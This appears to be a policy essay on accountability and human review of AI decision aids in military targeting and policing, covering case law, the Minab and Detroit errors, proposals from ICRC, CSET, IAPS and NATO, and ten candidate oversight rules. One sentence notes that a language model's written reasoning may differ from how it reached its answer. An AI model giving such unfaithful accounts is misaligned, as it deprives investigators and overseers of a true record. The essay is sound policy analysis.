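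The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't settle who is responsible for a decision made with a machine. Under the ICC statute, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to act. That comes close to punishing negligence, but the doctrine applies only if the subordinates committed a crime. If they all made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

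National military law can punish carelessness as dereliction of duty, though criminal charges are rare. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. It disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. The UN mission's finding that the failure at Minab went beyond negligence is therefore important, although the United States doesn't belong to the ICC.

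### When states and suppliers pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a victim generally doesn't have to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. If an attack broke the law, then, there is in principle no gap in state responsibility. But a reasonable mistake may not break the rule on precautions, and victims seldom have a court to go to. National courts generally grant foreign states immunity for the acts of their armed forces in war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

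After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law bars such suits over wartime combat. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement of that case, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

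American military suppliers have another defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives a supplier a good reason to disclose, for example, that its tool doesn't check how old the intelligence is. The defence is harder to apply to software that changes every week, since it may be unclear which version the government approved.

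The EU's new liability rules for civilian products cover software sold from 9 December 2026. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so an innocent person held overnight in a cell without suffering a medical injury would normally need another kind of claim.

### Suspicion, civil claims and evidence in policing

A police officer's responsibility usually depends first on whether there were lawful grounds to act. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1996), a Northern Irish case that English courts follow, the House of Lords held that an arresting officer must personally suspect the person, on reasonable grounds. Information from others can supply those grounds, but a superior's order alone can't, and an alert that shows a name without reasons seems similar to such an order.

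American courts consider all the circumstances when deciding whether police had grounds for a search or an arrest. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court let police rely on a trained drug-detection dog that had performed well in controlled tests, as long as the defendant could challenge the evidence. Judges could treat facial recognition similarly. An alert from a system as precise as the Metropolitan Police's cameras could then justify a brief stop, but a lead as unreliable as the one in Detroit could not justify an arrest.

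An officer using a fairly reliable machine is still responsible for making easy checks. In 2009 a number-plate reader in San Francisco misread one digit on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus, and officers looking for a grey GMC truck stopped her at gunpoint. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful because nobody had confirmed the plate by eye. The city later settled for $495,000.

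Someone who sues the police in England over a detention doesn't need to prove negligence. The police must show that the detention was lawful, and the chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful conduct. In the United States, *qualified immunity* protects individual officers unless they violated a clearly established right, which usually requires an earlier decision on similar facts. The first people harmed by a new tool are the least likely to find such a decision. They can sue the city, which doesn't have this immunity, but they must show that its own policy or custom caused the violation.

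Courts can also exclude evidence, though they often don't. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that should have been removed five months earlier, and they found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence, but said that reckless or systemic errors could justify excluding evidence. A defence lawyer could argue that a known software fault is systemic if police use the software thousands of times. English judges have broader discretion to exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair.

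### Objections that remain if the software is accurate

A common moral objection is that software treats a person as a statistic. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one of them probably didn't pay, yet it seems unfair to make a particular spectator pay, because the evidence would be the same if she had bought a ticket. All evidence relies on generalisations, including the assumption that eyewitnesses usually recognise faces, but a score based on other people's behaviour still differs from evidence about what this person did. The objection is therefore strong against many risk scores but weak against software that finds a suspect's own message.

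Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, sees an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings, but argues that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the people they attack. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with the same main title, calls Sparrow's contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since the crew of a long-range gun never sees its victims either. With a decision aid, respect probably depends more on whether the officer tried to find out who was there.

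Another objection is that an officer who can't explain a recommendation can't give reasons for acting on it. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and "the computer ranked him highly" is a poor answer. People can't always explain their hunches either, and Matthias notes that we can't look inside other people's heads. We decide whom to trust through examinations and observation, and we can test software too. Test results may justify buying a tool, but a relative or defendant wants the reasons for one particular decision. An officer can give those reasons only if the tool shows the evidence behind its recommendation in a form the officer can read and assess.

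Critics also fear that people will lose the skill and moral habits that good judgement requires. An officer who approves software's proposals for years may become less able to recognise when restraint is right. The best reply is that people have always given up some skills for better tools, and few regret no longer calculating a shell's path by hand. That argument is weaker for the judgement an officer is there to provide than for arithmetic, unless the force makes its staff practise without the tool.

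Finally, making decisions easier may lead to more use of force. According to Trabucco and Larsen, Gospel can produce 200 targets in 10 days, while 25 to 30 analysts would need 200 days. If an army attacked every target at that pace, the share of wrongful attacks would have to fall by 95 per cent to keep the number of wrongful attacks the same.

Supporters reply that accurate aids could reduce civilian harm. Software might notice a family entering a building or propose a smaller bomb, and a commander with precise targets has less reason to shell a whole district. On this view, an army that refused such help would expose civilians to avoidable danger. This is a serious argument for aids that detect civilians and for using the time saved to check targets, but it is less convincing when an army uses that time to attack more targets.

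### Where war and policing differ

Police in a democracy claim their authority from the people they police, who can vote out a government that buys a tool they dislike. This consent is imperfect, since a neighbourhood that bears most of the surveillance may be outvoted every time. But families in Minab or Gaza have no vote on American or Israeli targeting software, so they depend more on law and on the attackers' restraint.

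A person on trial is presumed innocent until the state proves guilt, because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. There is no trial before an attack in war, and the closest rule, in Additional Protocol I, is that someone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the protocol doesn't specify how much doubt. A 90 per cent score wouldn't be enough to convict anyone, but military lawyers generally accept that a commander may act on less certainty than a court requires, since waiting can also lead to deaths.

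Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants, even sleeping ones, because of their status as members of the enemy's forces. Police need a reason connected to what a person has done or is about to do. Software that recognises an enemy tank crew therefore helps soldiers judge whether they may lawfully attack, while software that recognises a type of person often doesn't help police judge whether they have legal grounds to act.

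This difference favours military aids in a war between uniformed armies. Against a group without uniforms, analysts have to infer membership from a person's conduct and contacts, much as a detective would, but their suspect may be killed before anyone finds a mistake. The moral case for requiring evidence about the individual is therefore strongest in this kind of war, although the law requires less proof there than a criminal court would.

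## Rules for human-machine teams: the case for and against

The case for binding rules starts from the evidence on human review. A rule that requires a person to approve a recommendation doesn't ensure that anyone exercises judgement, because that person may have no way of checking it. Existing rules seldom deal with this problem. Military rules mostly concern weapons, and police rules mostly concern data or facial recognition, so an officer can comply with all of them and still approve a recommended name or building after a glance.

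On this argument, lawmakers can specify what good review requires. A reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the software, time to look at it, some knowledge of how the software fails, and the authority to say no. An inspector can check for all of these without deciding whether a particular strike or arrest was right. For example, the inspector can use staff rosters and a day's target list to work out how many minutes each reviewer had per target.

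The argument for making the rules compulsory depends on incentives. Checks use the organisation's staff and time, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it, so a commander or chief constable in a hurry has a reason to skip the checks. Reviews by the Pentagon's civilian harm teams were routine but optional, and nobody carried one out for the school in Minab.

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence for particular rules. Researchers have tested most remedies in short experiments, not in a working headquarters or police station, so any rules should require forces to measure whether the checks work.

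### What others have proposed

Writing for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun focus on where states should negotiate rules for decision aids. States could add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or cover them only in general discussions of military AI. The weapons talks offer years of expertise, but they would probably cover only the few decision aids that most resemble weapons. Those talks also avoid focusing on any one technology, so diplomats might miss lessons from AI in health care and law enforcement. A separate process could draw on those lessons but would take time and might produce conflicting rules. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a separate process, but they don't propose what its rules should be.

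The ICRC argues that a decision aid built into a weapon platform is a *means* of warfare, and that one that influences how forces use weapons is a *method*. On this view, states would have to conduct legal reviews of both kinds, and Maven would almost certainly need one.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision aids. One named person would answer for each attack that involved AI-generated targets, and operators would carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would also keep logs and the software's written reasoning, and conduct legal reviews. This is the most specific of the military proposals, but it doesn't limit workload. If 20 people working 12 hours each had to review 1,000 targets at three stages, they would have 4.8 minutes per review.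 A language model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so investigators would need the underlying evidence too.

CSET addresses its recommendations to commanders, who would decide when and where to allow a tool, require operators involved in lethal operations to pass exams, and have their units certified regularly. A responsible-AI officer in each unit would record software flaws and user mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. Armed forces already know how to run programmes like this, but a commander could ignore the advice.

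The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress. It would exempt some urgent defensive systems and would not cover software that only gives advice. The group also wants suppliers to document tests, training data and known failures before they win a contract.

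NATO's research organisation, the STO, released *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* in January 2026. The report distinguishes control in real time from control in advance, and control by one person from control spread among several. It lists 17 methods, including design guidelines, measures of what operators understand about a situation, and training for organisations. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the researchers found no universal solution. That is a good reason to vary rules by task, but the report isn't binding.

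In Britain, chief constables have signed the NPCC's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023). UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* reports that, under the covenant's principles, forces' use of AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Another principle is "Maximum Transparency by Default", according to CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025). The chiefs also have a Responsible AI Checklist, which the NPCC describes as one of several tools to support responsible and transparent use.

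An inspector can't tell from the word "robust" how many false matches are too many. The College of Policing's guidance, *Governance*, calls independent scrutiny vital but advisory, and leaves the decision to deploy AI with the chief constable.

| Proposal | Who would act | Main demand | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and Bruun | States | Consider separate talks on decision aids | None |
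| ICRC | States | Legal review of aids that influence the use of weapons | Each state reviews its own |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The Pentagon | A named person, repeated review, logs | An internal directive |
| CSET | Commanders | Qualified operators, certified units, incident records | The chain of command |
| ARI | Congress | Five seconds before an autonomous attack, certification before purchase | A law, with waivers |
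| NATO STO | Designers and armed forces | A choice of 17 methods | None |
| Police covenant | British police forces | General principles | Mainly the forces themselves |

These proposals cover training, records and responsibility fairly well. They are weaker on how to check whether reviewers catch errors, what happens to someone who refuses to approve a target, and when a force must stop using a tool. The ten candidate rules below cover all of these.

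### Rules for the decision itself

For some judgements, the rules could allow software to supply facts but not recommendations. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. It gives the hypothetical example of a wanted commander who is near an important cultural site and is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks. A strike might be lawful and still wreck the talks. If the law reserved this judgement to people, software could describe the site and estimate the harm, but it could not rank "strike" above "wait". This would prevent a recommendation from swaying a choice that has no correct answer, as one did with the American cadets. However, commanders would lose some good advice, and the line would be hard to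 draw because a low damage estimate already encourages a strike.

A second rule would require tools to show where information came from, how old it is and what evidence contradicts it. On many screens, an old record looks much like a new one. Suppliers would have to connect databases that organisations have kept apart for years, which is expensive. Warnings become less useful when there are too many, so the strongest warning should be kept for a real conflict in the evidence, such as a building that has changed since anyone last confirmed its use. If a source is secret, the screen can show its date and type without naming it.

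A rule that reviewers record their own view before seeing the software's advice would make them less likely to follow that advice, whether it was good or bad. It would also achieve little if they looked at the same evidence as the software. A better rule would probably require at least one reviewer to work from different evidence, such as a new, unlabelled satellite image. A patrol officer can't form a view before an alert, because the alert identifies which car to check, but can compare the car with the record before stopping it.

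A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write, and it would stop people from approving recommendations almost instantly. According to ARI, people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A five-second minimum might help a missile crew watching a single aircraft. It would make almost no difference to the review of a list of buildings, since even the 20-second checks that sources described for Lavender are four times as long. A reviewer could also wait out the required time without checking anything. A limit on cases per reviewer, with a list of required checks, would be harder to evade, but it would mean hiring more reviewers or approving fewer cases.

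### Rules for measuring performance

Regularly testing reviewers on old cases with planted errors would show how many mistakes they miss, though it would take some staff time. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a hospital with a red cross on its roof might still miss a school that the database lists as a barracks.

Logs would help investigators who otherwise can't reconstruct what a reviewer saw. They should record the software version, the evidence and warnings on the screen, how long the reviewer looked and what the reviewer decided. Storage is fairly cheap, but a stolen log could reveal secret sources. Logs can also distort decisions, because accepting the software's advice is quicker if staff have to write a reason only when they override it. Supervisors can reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff accepted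 the advice.

Training matters because people often misunderstand what a tool does. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would need a deliberate human step. As ARI recounts, an officer then ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, without knowing or remembering that this would make the system attack automatically. The system shot down an American jet.

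A training rule should therefore require people to pass a test, not just attend a course. Training all 147,000 officers in England and Wales for one day a year would take about 1.2 million hours, a fifth of the time the government expects AI to save. Forces could reduce the hours by training only the officers who use the riskier tools.

### Rules for when something goes wrong

A junior analyst who doubts a target may worry about delaying an operation or annoying a superior. A rule could let anyone in the process put a target on hold until a second person had checked it, and forbid punishment for doing so in good faith. An army can't let its members ignore lawful orders whenever they disagree, so the commander could still overrule the analyst, but would have to sign for that decision. Some people would raise weak objections, and each would take time to check.

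Forces also tend to keep using a tool while they investigate a serious error. A suspension rule would set the trigger before anyone has a mistake to defend. The Metropolitan Police's cameras produced ten false alerts in a year. If nothing about the system or its use changed, chance alone would produce 15 or more false alerts in about one year in 12, but 20 or more in only about one year in 300. A trigger of 20 false alerts a year would therefore rarely suspend use without a real problem, though the police would have to adjust it if they scanned more faces.

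A change of setting should also trigger suspension. ARI describes how Maven's image recognition, trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use for tracking refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Engineers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. Suspension takes away a useful tool during an operation, and an enemy might fake errors to cause it. A force can limit both problems by suspending only the faulty function.

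Finally, public reports would let outsiders judge whether a tool and its reviewers work. Useful reports would give the numbers of recommendations, overrides, known errors and seeded errors that reviewers caught. Collecting these figures takes staff time, and managers may be tempted to improve them without improving the reviews.

The rules would have to differ between a patrol, an investigation and a strike:

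| Rule | Patrol | Investigation | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved judgement | Whether to stop or search | Whether to arrest or charge | Whether to attack and whether civilian harm would be excessive |
| Display | When and why a car or face went on the list | Image quality and the other candidates | Dates of the latest image and the last check on the building's use |
| Independent view | The officer compares the car or face by eye | Evidence from outside the search | An analyst sees a recent image without the label |
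| Review time | A few seconds, or more if nobody is in danger | Required checks before a warrant | A limit on targets per reviewer, except in urgent defence |
| Seeded errors | Replayed alerts | Searches without the culprit's photograph | Old targets whose use has changed |
| Logs | The alert, the response and the result | Prompts, drafts and candidates, available to the defence | Evidence, warnings and who dismissed them |
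| Training | A short test on false alerts | An exam on corroboration | A formal qualification |
| Refusal | The officer may let the person go | The detective may decline to seek a warrant | The analyst may put the target on hold |
| Suspension | Too many false alerts | A wrongful arrest with a cause that other cases may share | A strike on a civilian site, a major update or a new region |
| Public reporting | Figures for each deployment | Yearly searches, arrests and errors | Yearly totals, with details for cleared inspectors |

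### Minab and Detroit under these rules

The display rule would have had the best chance of catching the error at Minab if the military had connected its databases. The entry for the school could then have shown the old military label next to the analyst's remarks from 2019. Displaying both would have caused almost no delay, but someone would have had to look into the conflict. If 200 of 1,000 targets had similar conflicts and each took half an hour to resolve, 20 reviewers would have needed five hours. With 800 conflicts, they would have needed 20 hours. Commanders could also have attacked the targets without conflicts first. Nothing publicly known about the school suggests that waiting a day would have mattered militarily.

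An analyst who saw a recent image without the label might also have recognised the painted walls and football pitch, perhaps within minutes. But CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If so, a better display might not have helped much without the rule on refusal, which would have required a commander to sign for each target an analyst had put on hold. Training might have corrected the belief that Maven checked for stale intelligence. After the strike, a suspension rule could have stopped attacks on other sites with equally old labels until someone checked them.

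In Detroit, the most useful rule would have been the requirement for evidence from outside the facial recognition search. The detective could have asked where Robert Williams was on the day of the theft, or looked for a witness who had been in the shop. This might have taken a few hours or days. About ten months passed between the search and the arrest, so a minimum review time would have made no difference.

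The written warning on the examiner's report was not enough. A display rule could have helped the magistrate, who might have hesitated after learning that Williams was the ninth candidate in a search that used a poor image.

### Opponents who accept no delay

The most serious military objection is that an opponent may not follow such rules. A side that takes an hour to check a missile launcher when its opponent takes a minute may lose the launcher, and perhaps its own soldiers. A summary of a NATO STO symposium warns of the opposite danger, that attention to how people use technology will again become "the first victim of speed".

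War on the Rocks accepts the need to match opponents' capabilities, but argues that restraint is a strategic advantage for democracies because it holds alliances together and keeps the public's consent. This argument is plausible over a long war, but less persuasive when a crew has ten seconds to decide what to do about an incoming missile.

The objection is therefore strong for urgent defence and much weaker for buildings, which don't move. In urgent defence, commanders can exercise most of their control by setting limits in advance. For buildings, the checks mainly require more staff. Checking 1,000 targets a day for an hour each would take 84 people working 12-hour shifts. Even if software lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, the total with checkers would be only 104. The army would have to train the checkers before a war, and some targets would need more than an hour,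 but the speed of modern war doesn't by itself make the checks impossible.

Software could also do some of the checking. The same article proposes a "live red team", an AI system that looks for legal, ethical and strategic problems with each target. It could compare old and new images of every site. The red team would need separate evidence, because a second program that relies on the same out-of-date database may repeat the first one's mistake.

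### Secrecy

Armed forces can't publish everything about how they choose targets. An enemy who knew that a tool ignored ambulances would have a reason to move weapons in them. Police have a similar problem with criminals who want to fool number-plate readers. The College of Policing's guidance says police forces should weigh transparency against the risk of cyberattacks.

This is a good argument for keeping some details secret, but not for avoiding inspection. Inspectors with security clearance can read the logs, and a force can publish totals after a delay. An overall error rate seldom helps criminals, though the police might want to keep it secret because it could embarrass them.

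### Ben Green's critique

Rules on human oversight might also make matters worse. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. The promise of oversight therefore makes faulty or controversial tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid blame for the harm those tools cause. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers often have many cases and little time, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

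In Detroit, for example, the police could use a search that returned many wrong faces because, on paper, a detective would confirm the match. The warning on the report made the practice look more careful than it was.

Green wants institutions to provide the main safeguard. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most oversight policies leave the person harmed to show that something went wrong.

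His critique applies to the ten rules too. A force could adopt all of them, test its reviewers with easy errors and then advertise the tool as safe. Seeded errors and suspension triggers offer some protection, because a fair test can show that review doesn't work and make the organisation stop using the tool. They protect much better if somebody outside the force chooses the test cases and sets the pass mark.

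Green's approach suits a city police force better than an army at war. A council can hold a public hearing on patrol software, but a government can't do the same for every classified targeting tool. A legislative committee with access to secret test results is probably the nearest substitute, though it gives the public much less say. Requiring approval in advance also does harm if it delays a tool that would have prevented mistakes.

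### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose new rules argue that commanders and police already have to act reasonably. They could add that a checklist may lead people to think less. An officer who has completed every step might assume the arrest is lawful, and a force might use the completed checklist to defend itself in court.

Lawmakers can deal with part of this problem by stating that complying with the rules is no defence to an unlawful arrest or attack. The rules would also make existing law easier to apply, since a court could use a log to check what the officer saw. This is a stronger argument for compulsory records than for a fixed method of review, because nobody can recreate a screen that the software didn't save, whereas courts and commanders can adapt their standards of care to the circumstances.

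### When a ban would be better

Some uses may be so hard to check that no rule on review can make them acceptable. A reasonable test is whether a competent reviewer, with the time and evidence actually available, could find a typical error. A person can usually confirm a number plate in seconds. If software uses someone's neighbourhood and friends to predict that he will commit a crime, the reviewer has nothing to compare the prediction with, since the crime hasn't happened.

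Software that nominates people to be killed based on their phone calls and movements has a similar problem, because properly checking a nomination can take a full investigation. A government could ban the use of the software's scores as grounds for an attack but still let analysts use them to decide whom to investigate. Analysts would then find fewer targets and miss some real militants who would go on to kill people. That is a serious harm, and governments would disagree about whether sparing civilians justified it.

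In some ways a ban is easier to enforce than a rule requiring careful review. An inspector can more easily find out whether an army keeps a scored list of people than whether its officers considered each name carefully. But the ban would need to describe what the software does, because an army could try to avoid a ban on "AI targeting systems" by calling its list a database.
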